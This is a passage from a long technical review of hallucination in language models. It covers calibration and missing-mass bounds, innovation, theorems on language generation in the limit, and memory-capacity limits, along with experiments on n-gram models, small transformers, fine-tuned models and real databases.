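The proof has two cases, depending on how much probability the model gives to its most probable unseen statement. If that statement gets at most q(U)/(K+1), so does every other unseen statement. At most K of them are true, so the true ones together hold at most K/(K+1) of q(U), and the rest, at least q(U)/(K+1), is on falsehoods. If the most probable statement gets more than q(U)/(K+1), it is almost certainly false, because the model had no basis for choosing it over any other, and its probability alone exceeds the bound.

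The guaranteed rate is tiny, about 0.1% in the example, and it shrinks as the number of facts grows. The argument is more useful than the number, because it shows that no way of distributing the 20% over the unseen statements lowers the average hallucination rate. A model that spreads it evenly hallucinates 19.8% of the time. A model that puts all 20% on a single unseen statement has a 1% chance of never hallucinating and a 99% chance of hallucinating 20% of the time, which also averages 19.8%.

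### What giving up calibration achieves

The next table compares four models in the same world. The figures follow from the definitions.

| Model | Miscalibration | Innovation rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, knows the seen facts | 0 | 20% | 19.8% |
| Only repeats seen facts | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Bets 20% on one unseen statement | 0.2 | 20% | 20%, with a 99% chance |
| Gives every statement the same probability | 0 | 99% | 98% |

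If the bet fails, the second and third models are equally miscalibrated, but one never hallucinates and the other hallucinates a fifth of the time. Kalai and Vempala's bound gives no positive minimum hallucination rate for either, because the miscalibration cancels the missing mass. The models differ in their innovation rates, and giving up calibration reduces hallucination only if the model also produces fewer unseen statements.

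More data makes a new statement in this world less likely to be true, because fewer truths are left to find. Suppose the training data grew to contain 190 of the 200 truths. Only ten of the remaining 9,810 statements would then be true, so 99.9% of possible new statements would be false, up from 99.0%. A calibrated model would still hallucinate less, because fewer truths would be missing from its training data and it would make fewer new statements. Das and Srivastava apply the same reasoning to systems that look things up in a database. If one counts the database as training data, the system can still produce statements that are in neither.

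This is a strong case for innovation as the nearer cause, but it leaves open why a model innovates at one rate and not another. Calibration answers that, since a calibrated model in this kind of world innovates at about the rate of the missing mass. Das and Srivastava can recover only a much weaker link without the assumption about frequencies:

$$q(U)\;\ge\;\frac{p(U)}{K+1}-\text{Mis}(q,p)$$

The K + 1 allows for a model grouping one unseen truth with all the seen facts, which would dilute its probability. For the calibrated model in the example, this guarantees an innovation rate of at least 0.1%, when the actual rate is 20%. For any realistic number of facts, it guarantees practically nothing. The two theories are therefore more compatible than the word "rival" implies. Finite log-loss makes a model innovate at all, calibration makes it innovate often, and some of what it produces is false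 because it has no way to distinguish new truths from falsehoods.

### An experiment with customer reviews

Das and Srivastava first repeated an experiment by Miao and Kearns, in which simple models learn made-up biographical records. Every new record the models produced was false, so the innovation and hallucination rates were identical. They concede that this was predictable, because the records have no structure that would let a model derive a new true one.

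Their second experiment used a public set of about 3,000 customer reviews. They removed the punctuation and kept reviews of at most 20 words, which left 2,350 different reviews. They trained six n-gram models, which predict each word from the one to six words before it, and counted a generated text as an innovation if it was not in the training set. To measure hallucination, they labelled about 900 generated texts by hand as possible reviews or not, and asked four large language models a similar question. In all five sets of labels, the hallucination rate closely tracked the innovation rate across the six models.

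The judges assessed whether a text looked like a review, not whether it was true, so a fluent review of a meal nobody ate would pass. The design also makes a correlation between novelty and incoherence easy to get, because context length drives both. A model trained on 2,350 short texts produces mostly new and garbled sentences with one word of context, and can do little except copy with six. There are also only six models. The experiment shows that novelty goes with incoherence in very weak models, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern ones.

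There is good reason to doubt that innovation causes hallucination if innovation means new wording. According to *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024), 93% of the ten-token sequences generated by Pythia-12B were absent from its training data. By that measure almost every long sentence is an innovation, whether true or false. The theory covers statements in any wording, so a fair test has to compare meanings. Das and Srivastava tried this too, counting a text as new only if its similarity score with every training text was below 0.95, and got much the same result. But a sentence with the wrong birthday has nearly the same meaning as one with the right birthday, so a similarity score could easily miss the errors that matter most here.

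Novelty and quality can rise together. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, compared a 7-billion-parameter OLMo base model with its post-trained version on creative tasks. When the models wrote lines of poetry, the share of five-token sequences absent from the training data was 41% for the base model and 71% for the post-trained one. Quality, scored by GPT-4o from 0 to 1, rose from 0.39 to 0.62. As expected, raising the base model's temperature increased novelty and eventually lowered quality. The comparison covers only one pair of models. It counts against a general link between novelty and error, but it does not bear directly on invented facts, because a line of poetry cannot be false.

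### New statements that must be true

The argument depends on the assumption that no unseen statement looks more likely to be true than another. That assumption fails wherever a model generalises correctly. For example, a model that has learned how numbers work can write new inequalities such as 572 < 120523 with an innovation rate near 100% and no errors.

Das and Srivastava allow for some departure from the assumption by replacing K with rK in their first bound, where r is Kalai and Vempala's limit on how far one unseen statement's chance of being true can exceed the average. In the earlier case, a pattern narrows the possibilities for the 100 unseen facts to 200 candidates, each with an even chance of being true. There r is 49.5 and rK/|U| is exactly 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

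Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study how much structure can help a model. In their game, an adversary picks a "language", meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a list of candidates given to the algorithm. The adversary reveals the valid strings one at a time, in an order that eventually includes all of them. After each one, the algorithm has to output a valid string that has not yet been revealed, and it gets no feedback. They prove that, for every list whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm eventually stops making mistakes.

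For example, suppose each candidate language consists of the multiples of some whole number, and the adversary has revealed 12 and 18. The language could be the multiples of 1, 2, 3 or 6. The algorithm cannot tell which, but it can safely output 24, which belongs to all four. Neither 24 nor 25 has been revealed, but the algorithm can be sure only of 24, because 25 belongs only to the multiples of 1.

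Every output in this game has to be new, so the innovation rate is always 100%. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, prove that the lowest achievable error rate still depends on the list of candidates. For each rate above zero, up to 100%, they construct a list on which some algorithm can keep its long-run error rate down to that level and no algorithm can do better. If innovation alone caused hallucination, the error rate would be high on every list.

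At one extreme, the list contains every infinite set of whole numbers. The adversary always reveals a number larger than any that either player has mentioned, so it skips every guess and the algorithm never produces a valid number. This is very close to the case of strangers' birthdays, because what has already appeared doesn't help predict what else is valid.

Another of their lists mixes rules with arbitrary choices. The strings come in bundles arranged as a branching tree. The first bundle on any path has one string, the second has two, the third has three, and so on. A language consists of all the bundles along one endless path. Once the adversary reveals one string from a bundle, the algorithm can infer that the rest are valid. But when the adversary finishes a bundle, the algorithm has no information about which branch comes next and may guess wrong. If the adversary works along the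 path in order, the algorithm makes at most ten errors over the first ten bundles, which contain 55 strings, and at most a hundred over the first hundred, which contain 5,050, so the share of errors falls towards zero even though they never stop.

Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, find a similar division with finite amounts of data. They first prove, without assuming anything about calibration, that true training data alone are not enough to prevent hallucination. In their example, a learner has to choose between a model that hardly ever hallucinates and one that always does. In the worst case, it picks the bad one more than a third of the time.

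They then suppose that the learner knows something about which sets of facts are possible. They measure how varied these sets can be by their VC dimension, the largest number of statements for which every combination of true and false is possible. If this is a finite number d, a learner can, with high probability, keep its hallucination rate below ε while giving unseen statements at least as much probability as the source does. It needs a number of examples roughly proportional to (d/ε) ln(1/ε).

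For birthdays, d is the number of people, because anyone might or might not have been born on 1 January, regardless of when everyone else was born, so the learner would need more examples than there are people. For facts that follow a compact rule, d can be small. The method of Wu and colleagues isn't computationally practical, but it shows exactly what Das and Srivastava's assumption excludes. Innovation is harmful where the facts are arbitrary, and the theorem gives no reason to expect harm elsewhere.

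### The price of covering everything

An algorithm can avoid errors by producing only some of the valid outputs. The one in the example with 12 and 18 outputs only multiples of 6, even if all whole numbers are valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm may keep restricting its output to smaller and smaller parts of the language. They compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs.

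Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that for most lists of candidate languages, no model that generates text token by token can eventually produce every unseen valid string and nothing invalid. The proof relies on older results by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin, who showed that valid examples alone are usually not enough to identify the language. If a model could produce exactly the valid strings, one could test any string by checking whether the model gives it a positive probability. Those tests would supply invalid examples as well as valid ones, which is enough to identify the language and so contradicts the older results. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, also prove that the trade-off between producing every valid string and avoiding invalid ones is inherent, and characterise the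 lists that escape it.

Pre-training pushes a model toward coverage, because finite log-loss requires giving some probability to everything the source can produce. So on most lists, a pre-trained model cannot avoid errors completely, even in a world with plenty of structure. This supports Das and Srivastava's conclusion without their assumption that unseen statements look alike. But the result again concerns only whether errors are possible and does not bound their rate.

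The trade-off is also milder than it first appears. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) presents an algorithm that eventually makes no errors and still covers a fixed share of the language, whatever the adversary does. Their later paper, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025), raises the guaranteed share from an eighth to a half. No algorithm can guarantee more than a half, because the adversary can reveal half the strings before the algorithm generates them. If the adversary reveals only part of the language, the guarantee falls to half of that part's share.

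Allowing rare errors increases coverage in that last case. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, mix safe outputs with occasional exploratory guesses, so that errors continue forever but become ever rarer. When the adversary reveals almost none of the language, this method covers nearly all of it, while a method that must stop making errors can guarantee almost no coverage. In all these games the algorithm has unlimited time and knows the list of candidates, so the results show what is possible in principle, not what a trained network will do.

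### The reply about feedback

Das and Srivastava accept that innovation need not always lead to hallucination. They suggest reading their theorem as a result about innovation without feedback on meaning. If people evaluate a model's outputs and adjust the model accordingly, it may hallucinate less while still innovating.

The games support this reply. Kalavasis and colleagues show that full coverage without errors becomes possible for every numbered list if the algorithm also sees examples labelled as invalid. It can guess the first language on the list that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong language ahead of the right one eventually conflicts with a label, and once they all have, the guess is right and never changes. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) proves that, for finite lists, each answer to a yes-or-no question about a string's validity makes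 the task at least as easy as if the list were one language shorter.

Feedback works in these games because a single label can rule out a whole language, and with it many false strings. Feedback on birthdays is less informative, because telling a model that a stranger was not born on 15 June leaves 364 possible dates and reveals nothing about anyone else's birthday.

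## The case that limited memory is the cause, even for facts the model has seen

Suppose a model's training data contain every true statement, every other statement counts as false, and the training procedure labels examples of both. The model may reject any statement it doesn't recognise. The missing mass is zero, so Kalai and Vempala's bound gives no reason to expect errors. Guo and Li prove in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that a model with too little memory still accepts some false statements. Under log-loss, accepting them is the best use of its limited memory.

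### Recognising members of a set

Programmers faced the same task long before language models existed. A web browser, for example, might check every address against a list of dangerous sites that is too long to keep in memory. In 1970 Burton Bloom described a compact way to do such checks, now known as a Bloom filter.

The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. A hash function turns any text into a position that looks random but is always the same for the same text. To add an address, the program computes several such positions, say seven, and sets those bits to 1. To check an address, it looks at that address's seven positions. If any holds a 0, the address is certainly not on the list. If all seven hold a 1, the program accepts the address, although other addresses may have set those bits.

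So a Bloom filter never misses a listed address but sometimes accepts an unlisted one. With ten bits of memory per listed address, it wrongly accepts about 1 in 120 unlisted addresses. Better designs make fewer mistakes with the same memory, but a counting argument puts a limit on how few any design can make.

Suppose that n of u plausible statements are true, and that a filter accepts all the true ones and a fraction q of the false ones. If facts are rare, the filter accepts about qu statements in total, and its memory contents determine which ones. Any given contents work only if all n facts are among those statements, which is the case for about a fraction qⁿ of the possible sets of facts. To handle every possible set, the filter needs at least 1/qⁿ different memory contents, which takes n log₂(1/q) bits. With ten bits of memory per fact, q can be no lower than 1/1,024.

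The argument doesn't depend on how the memory works, so it applies both to a row of bits and to a neural network that has to recognise arbitrary facts.

### The memory each fact needs

A Bloom filter only accepts or rejects, whereas a model can give a statement any score between 0 and 1. Let f(x) be the share of facts that receive the score x, and g(x) the share of non-facts that do. Guo and Li prove that, as facts become a vanishing share of all plausible statements, the memory needed per fact is at least

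$$\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,g)=\sum_x f(x)\log_2\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\ \text{bits}$$

This sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which earlier measured a model's excess log-loss. It is zero when facts and non-facts receive each score equally often, and it grows as the scores separate them. A filter gives a score of 1 to every fact and to a fraction q of non-facts. The sum then has a single nonzero term, log₂(1/q), which matches the result of the counting argument.

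The formula can be explained with a very long list of scoring rules, each of which gives statements random scores with the frequencies in g. Each rule has a chance of about 2 to the power of −n·KL of giving the n facts scores with the frequencies in f, so a list of roughly 2 to the power of n·KL rules should contain one that does. The program only has to store that rule's position in the list, which takes n·KL bits. The rule scores the facts well, but its scores for everything else are still random, so some non-facts get high scores by chance.

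Guo and Li also prove that no method can work with less memory. The parameters must contain at least as much information about which statements are true as the scores do.

### What log-loss does with too little memory

Under log-loss, a fact with score x has a penalty of −ln x and a non-fact has a penalty of −ln(1 − x). For any pair of average penalties that isn't trivially easy to reach, Guo and Li find the distributions of scores that need the least memory. There is only one solution. Every fact receives the same score, x*. A fraction q of the non-facts also receives x*, and all the others receive 0. With b bits of memory per fact,

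$$q=2^{-b}$$

Giving doubtful non-facts a middling score of their own is worse than giving them 0. If a non-fact has a score that no fact has, the model has already distinguished it from the facts, so lowering its score to 0 reduces the penalty without using more memory. This leaves a positive score only for non-facts the model cannot distinguish from facts. Forgetting some of the facts is also a poor option, because the penalty for a fact grows without limit as its score approaches 0.

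With ten bits per fact, one non-fact in 1,024 receives the same score as the facts. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so about 0.36 wrong dates per person receive that score.

That figure assumes that the data cover only a small share of plausible names, say one in 1,000. Storing each fact exactly would then take about 20 bits. If the data covered every name, ten bits per fact would be just enough for exact storage, and the model would not have to accept any wrong dates.

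A program could also exploit the rule that everyone has exactly one birthday. Some data structures can store a ten-bit number for each known name in about ten bits, but they return an arbitrary number for any other name. If 365 of the 1,024 possible numbers stand for dates and the rest mean "unknown", the program gives the right date for every known person but invents one for 36% of other names.

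### Why no threshold removes the errors

A developer could try to remove these errors by accepting only statements that score above some threshold. A threshold below x* would accept the false statements along with the facts, and one above x* would reject every fact too. Rejecting half of the accepted statements at random would halve the false ones, to 1 in 2,048, but would also lose half of the facts.

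A model that used its memory differently could do much better. Guo and Li's second result shows that any procedure that ends in a yes or a no needs memory per fact of at least the KL divergence between its two acceptance rates. The table applies this bound to ten bits per fact, again assuming that facts are very rare.

| Facts accepted | Lowest possible share of non-facts accepted |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,024 |
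| 90% | about 1 in 3,200 |
| 50% | about 1 in 4.2 million |

A model that stored only half of its facts could use 20 bits on each and would accept almost no falsehoods. No threshold can turn the log-loss solution into this one, because its scores don't favour any half of the facts, so the developer would have to train for a different objective. Guo and Li stress that the share of accepted falsehoods still never reaches zero. In an unlimited universe of plausible statements, a model that recognises any share of the facts would need infinite memory to reject every non-fact.

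### Experiments with random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested the prediction using 15,145 random 15-letter strings as facts. They trained two-layer transformers with about 8,800, 15,100 and 33,100 parameters to score strings. Each training step used all the facts and an equal number of new random strings labelled false. In separate runs, they also varied how heavily the loss weighted facts relative to non-facts.

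The models gave most non-facts scores near 0 but gave some the same high scores as the facts. This was most visible when the facts' scores were tightly clustered. Guo and Li calculated the smallest KL divergence that could produce each model's average losses, and the measured divergence was about 12% above that minimum. In one run that weighted facts and non-facts equally, the minimum was 1.6 bits per fact. Under the theory, a third of all non-facts would share the facts' score at that value. Weighting facts more heavily made the models recognise facts better but also accept many more non-facts.

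The theorem assumes that facts are rare, so Guo and Li also varied the share of all possible strings that were facts. The divergence was 12% to 20% above the minimum when that share was 0.3% or 3%, and 40% to 45% above it when the share was 30%.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pre-trained language model with two billion parameters, in twelve runs with 10,000 facts each. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. The facts were either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, which identify books. The false ISBNs had genuine prefixes and correct check digits, so the model couldn't reject them by their form. The divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum for both kinds of number. Pre-training made the model learn faster but did not noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and errors.

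These results support the predicted shape of the errors, at least for models trained to judge labelled statements. Pre-training provides no such labels, and the small transformers output only a single score, so they could not write text.

### How many bits a model can store

The theory matters in practice only if memory is scarce, which isn't obvious from measurements of how much a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on made-up biographies with randomly chosen birthdays, cities, universities and employers. Because the details were random, they could calculate how many bits a model must have stored to recall them as well as it did. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models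 memorize?*, estimated 3.6 bits per parameter by training GPT-style models on random data. A similar experiment with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8.

| Source | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random data | 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures per fact | 1 |
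| Guo and Li | Random strings, small transformers | About 2 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | About 0.8 |
| Guo and Li | IDs and ISBNs, LoRA add-on | 0.17 to 0.27 per trainable parameter |

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. At 10 bits per fact, it could store 1.4 billion facts.

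Guo and Li reply that the memory budget for a given set of rare facts is far smaller than the total capacity, and Allen-Zhu and Li's own results support them. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for useful facts shown 100 times fell by a factor of 20. At that rate, the model with 7 billion parameters would have room for only 35 million ten-bit facts. Starting each useful text with a special marker, like a website's name, reduced the loss to a factor of two. With 1,000 exposures per fact, the junk had little effect on capacity.

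Guo and Li also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 made-up profiles. A model with 253 million parameters recalled only about 40% of the facts about people who appeared four times in training. For the rest, it produced fluent but false profiles. But at 2 bits per parameter, it had room for more than 1,200 bits per profile, so it probably wasn't short of space but had seen each person too few times. The theorem still applies, since it concerns only the information that training put into the parameters. However, more repetition would help such a model more than a larger size would.

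### Rules and facts share one budget

Language models also have to learn grammar, arithmetic and other patterns. Guo and Li argue that training favours these, because a common pattern reduces the loss on far more text than a rare fact does. Xu and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. They divide the information that a model holds about its training data into three parts that add up exactly:

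$$\text{total}=\text{rules}+\text{arbitrary facts}+\text{record of which examples were in the data}$$

The last part doesn't help the model answer questions. A model that does better on its training examples than on new ones must hold at least some of it.

Let C be the total budget in bits and n the number of arbitrary facts. Let C_rule be the least information that identifies the rules as reliably as the model does, and C_gen the least that could explain the gap between its performance on old and new examples. If the model recognises every arbitrary fact and facts are rare, the share of non-facts it accepts is at least

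$$2^{-(C-C_{\text{rule}}-C_{\text{gen}})/n}$$

With a million facts and ten million bits of memory, the minimum is 1 in 1,024. If the rules take up two million of those bits, eight bits are left for each fact and the minimum rises to 1 in 256.

Xu and colleagues looked for this competition in an artificial world of people and relations, where pairs of arbitrary facts imply others, as knowing who someone's father is and who his mother is tells you who their grandmother is. They trained transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters to predict the next token in three-token statements such as "Alice, father, Bob". The training data contained all 24,704 arbitrary facts and some of the implied ones. They counted a wrong ending to an arbitrary fact as a hallucination if the model assigned it at least as much probability as the least probable true statement.

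Models of the same size generally accepted more wrong endings when the world had 6,400 rules than when it had 16 or 256, even though the number of facts was the same. Larger models were less affected. For small and medium-sized models, adding more implied facts to the training data helped only up to a point.

However, the count is strict. The least probable true statement might be an implied one that was never in the training data, and a single such statement can lower the threshold for counting every wrong ending. More rules may therefore increase the count by making implied facts harder, without pushing any arbitrary fact out of memory. Xu and colleagues did not measure the parts of the budget directly and describe the evidence as qualitative.

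Rules save memory too, because a model doesn't need to store what it can derive. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) fine-tuned models to answer 8,192 questions about made-up names. The models got 45% of the answers wrong when every answer was independent, but 9% wrong when the answers followed from only 820 underlying facts.

### Wrong answers about facts in the training data

In Guo and Li's solution, the model recognises every fact and errs only by accepting falsehoods. A model that has to supply an answer can also get a fact from its own training data wrong. Wang and colleagues calculate how often it must do so. If a question has K equally likely answers and the model stores r bits about each, its error rate D on questions it has seen satisfies

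$$\log_2 K-h(D)-D\log_2(K-1)\;\le\;r$$

where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). A birthday has 365 possible answers and takes 8.5 bits to store exactly. With only four bits for each, a model that always answers must get at least about 42% of them wrong, even though its training data contained them all. Questions it has never seen add a separate error, because there it can only guess.

To observe the two errors separately, Wang and colleagues assigned random digits to made-up names and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the pairs with LoRA add-ons of different sizes. The table gives the error rates on names the model had seen. Guessing would be wrong 90% of the time, and error rates on unseen names stayed close to 90% in a parallel test with another model.

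| Facts taught | Smallest add-on | Largest add-on |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5% | 2% |
| 2,048 | 12% | 3% |
| 8,192 | 70% | 11% |
| 28,672 | 88% | 71% |

These models probably had too little practice on each fact rather than too little space, although the pattern looks like memory filling up. Each fact appeared only 20 times in training. The largest add-on has about 50 million trainable parameters, so even at the 0.17 bits per parameter of Guo and Li's fine-tuning runs, it had room for about eight million bits. The 28,672 random digits amount to only 95,000 bits. The experiment still shows that a model can be trained on a fact and get it wrong nearly as often as one that was never in its training data.

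A model can also give a wrong answer when it has stored the right one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term "semantic illusion" for errors on questions that the same model answers correctly in another wording. Wang and colleagues' data show signs of this. With 8,192 facts, a 32-billion-parameter model got 33% of direct questions wrong but 57% of reworded ones. Missing information can't fully explain the extra errors, because the model could often recall those facts when asked directly.

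### How this differs from the calibration account

Under the memory account, the model gives a false statement the same score as a true one, so its confidence in the false statement is real. This differs from the calibration account, in which the model gives an invented birthday a probability of about 1/365 and only the wording makes it sound certain.

The theorem guarantees that some falsehoods score as high as the facts, but how high that is depends on the proportion of training statements that are true. In the ten-bit example, if half of them are true, minimizing log-loss gives a shared score of 99.9%. Only one in 365,000 of all plausible statements in that example is true, and if training used that proportion, the shared score would be about 0.3%.

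Each shared score is calibrated for its own training mix, so calibration and limited memory can occur together. Xu and colleagues explore this in an appendix, using a judge that gives statements scores calibrated in the same sense as Dawid's rain forecasts. If the judge accepts only statements that score at least 90%, it accepts at most one falsehood for every nine facts, but with little memory it may accept hardly any facts. A perfect judge is also calibrated in this sense, so this kind of calibration doesn't force hallucination. Xu and colleagues caution against equating it with Kalai and Vempala's generative calibration.

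Asking the same question repeatedly could help show whether missing data or limited memory is the cause. A model that has spread its probability over all the dates will usually give a different one each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday, while a model that has confused a false date with a stored fact should keep giving the same one. Limited memory is a more likely cause of invented references, because missing data can't explain them well and a title with its authors, journal and year takes many bits to store.

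The remedies also differ. If facts are missing from the data, a larger model trained on the same data will still lack them. If memory is the problem, more parameters should help, and so should repeating important facts or letting the model look them up in a database so it doesn't have to store them. Adding new facts to the data reduces the missing mass, but if the model's memory is fixed, it leaves fewer bits for each fact.

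There is good evidence that a model's size affects how many obscure facts it knows. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models did not do significantly better than older ones of the same size, whereas on reasoning tests small models have caught up with much larger old ones. Larger models usually train on more text, though, so size may not be the only reason. Li also scored refusals as wrong answers, so the results show how much models know, not how often they invent facts.

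### From judging statements to writing them

The memory theorem concerns a model that judges statements it is given. Guo and Li point out that it also covers judgements based on a model's own probabilities for text, such as the threshold rule in Kalai and colleagues' Is-It-Valid task. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model generates errors at least as often as this rule accepts them, which links the theorem to generation.

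The link is weak. If the rule recognises every fact and the model has ten bits per fact, the model must generate falsehoods at least 0.1% of the time, but the actual rate could be far higher. With 1,000 plausible names for each known one, the rule accepts about 356 false statements for every fact, so a model that chose evenly among the accepted statements would be wrong 99.7% of the time.

The rate at which a model with limited memory writes falsehoods could also be zero, because writing true statements is easier than recognising them. A model that stores one fact and repeats it forever needs hardly any memory and never errs. Limited memory therefore forces a model to write falsehoods only if something else makes it cover many facts, as log-loss does in pre-training.

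A base model is also trained without the labelled falsehoods that teach Guo and Li's models to reject. In the example with ten-bit numbers, the program answers "unknown" for 64% of strangers. For those strangers, a base model would have learned that a date comes next, and it would spread its probability over the dates as the calibration account describes. The two causes could then produce different errors in the same model, with a fixed false date for some strangers and a random one for the rest.

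Xu and colleagues' experiment comes closer to real pre-training, since their models learned by predicting tokens and never saw a statement labelled false. But Xu and colleagues still measured which endings would pass a threshold, not what the models wrote, and left the connection to open-ended generation for future work.

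## Does the share of facts seen once predict hallucination?

If missing facts cause hallucination, models trained on data with more singletons should hallucinate more, even when the amount of data stays the same. Miao and Kearns tested this in a February 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It was the first experimental test of Kalai and Vempala's theorem, and Kalai and Vempala reviewed it for the journal, so its reviewers were not fully independent.

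### Film records with a chosen singleton rate

Miao and Kearns took their facts from IMDb, an online film database. Each fact was a record of an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. They copied each record a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. They then drew 10,000 records at random, with replacement, to train each model. By changing the shape of the distribution, they could vary the singleton rate from almost 0 to almost 100%.

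The experiment used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each trained model generated 10,000 records, and any record outside the full set of true ones counted as a hallucination. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

A perfectly calibrated model would have hallucinated about twice as often, since the theorem's lower bound is the singleton rate minus miscalibration. Leaving out the small allowances, we can rearrange the bound to

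$$\text{Mis}(q,p)\;\ge\;\text{singleton rate}-q(H)$$

A model that hallucinates 50% of the time at a singleton rate of 100% must therefore have a miscalibration of at least 0.5, and one that hallucinates 20% of the time at a singleton rate of 40% must have at least 0.2. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. When nearly every record in the sample is a singleton, the next record from the source will almost certainly be new. But about half of what the models wrote was true, and they had presumably copied most of that from their training data, so they repeated known records far more often than the source would have.

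The slope of one half describes these models and doesn't follow from the theorem. Miao and Kearns say the relationship varied too much between models and data sets for them to derive precise coefficients, so they tested its direction rather than strictly checking the inequality.

Bigram models also make errors unrelated to missing facts. Such a model's choice of film depends on the co-star but not the actor, so it may pick a film in which the actor never appeared. A sample with more singletons contains more different records, so the model can combine them wrongly in more ways. Some of the rise may therefore come from this weakness, which is like the trigram model's confusion of "her mind" and "his mind". Trigram models gave qualitatively the same results, but they have a milder form of the same weakness.

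Miao and Kearns could calculate miscalibration exactly because they had created the source. For real data, they propose a substitute that compares the share of the training sample in each probability group with the probability the model gives that group. In the film experiment, the substitute rose along with exact miscalibration. But if the substitute is calculated from the model's own training sample, the bound is no longer guaranteed. A model that copied its training data exactly would match the sample perfectly, so the formula would put its hallucination rate at about the singleton rate, even though it would never state a falsehood. Using a fresh sample from the source would avoid this problem.

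### Repeating some of the examples

If miscalibration lowers the bound, deliberately making a model less calibrated might reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns did this to bigram models by counting some training records twice. Counting 312 of the 5,000 records twice halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Counting all 5,000 twice had no effect because it left every probability unchanged.

They then fine-tuned four older language models, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on sets of 10,000 made-up biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer, in one of several wordings. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. They measured hallucination in text the models wrote freely, and accuracy by having the models complete sentences such as "[Name]'s birthday is". Without any repetition, lower singleton rates led to faster learning, less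 hallucination and better accuracy.

Miao and Kearns got their most striking result with T5-Small at a singleton rate of 27.65%. After two-thirds of the training, they began repeating 5% of the biographies ten times each. Hallucination fell by about 40%, and accuracy stayed near its level before the change. A comparison model trained without repetition continued to hallucinate more, but its accuracy kept improving, so the repetition did prevent some further gain in accuracy.

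Late repetition instead increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Early repetition reduced hallucination in these models by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages made little difference in any of the four models.

The paper's introduction says hallucination fell significantly in 6 of 8 configurations (p < 0.01). But the paper's significance tests compare the distribution of miscalibration before and after the repetition. That distribution changed significantly in every configuration except those with a duplication factor of one. This is good evidence that repetition altered calibration, but it doesn't establish how reliably hallucination fell.

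Developers usually remove duplicates from training data so that models generalise better and memorise less. Miao and Kearns use their results to question whether developers should always do this. Their argument is reasonable for free-running text, but a model can make fewer false statements just by writing more often about the people it describes most accurately, which doesn't help a user who asks about somebody else. Miao and Kearns also warn that models may become biased towards the repeated facts, and that too much repetition could interfere with learning rules such as arithmetic.

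### Singleton rates in scientific data

Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the singleton rate in data from two real scientific databases by choosing which examples to include. They did not measure the rate in any pre-training corpus.

In the materials task, a model received a set of chemical elements, some required properties and the geometry of a crystal, and had to name the exact compound. A singleton was a set of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that occurred in only one training example. In the genomics task, the model had to find the one change to a stretch of 200 DNA bases that would produce given activity levels in three cell types. A singleton in this task was a stretch that overlapped no other example by more than 150 bases.

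They fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B at singleton rates from 0 to 100%, keeping the number of examples fixed. The test compounds were added to the database after the version used for training. In both tasks, a higher singleton rate led to more correct new answers. With 16 attempts per question, one version of gpt-oss found the right compound 21.3% of the time when trained with no singletons and 27.8% when trained with only singletons.

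When the test compounds came from the same version of the database as the training data, wrong new answers became more common too, as the theory predicts. On the later compounds, wrong answers became less common. Nearly all answers were new at every singleton rate, so each additional correct answer replaced a wrong one. The theory does not cover this case because the later compounds come from a noticeably different distribution.

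Variety alone didn't explain the effect of singletons. Uzunoglu and colleagues also built training sets that all had 10,000 examples and 5,000 sets of elements, and discoveries still increased as the singleton rate rose from 0 to 40%. The effect also depended on calibration. After three or five passes through the data, calibration error rose with the singleton rate, but discoveries no longer did.

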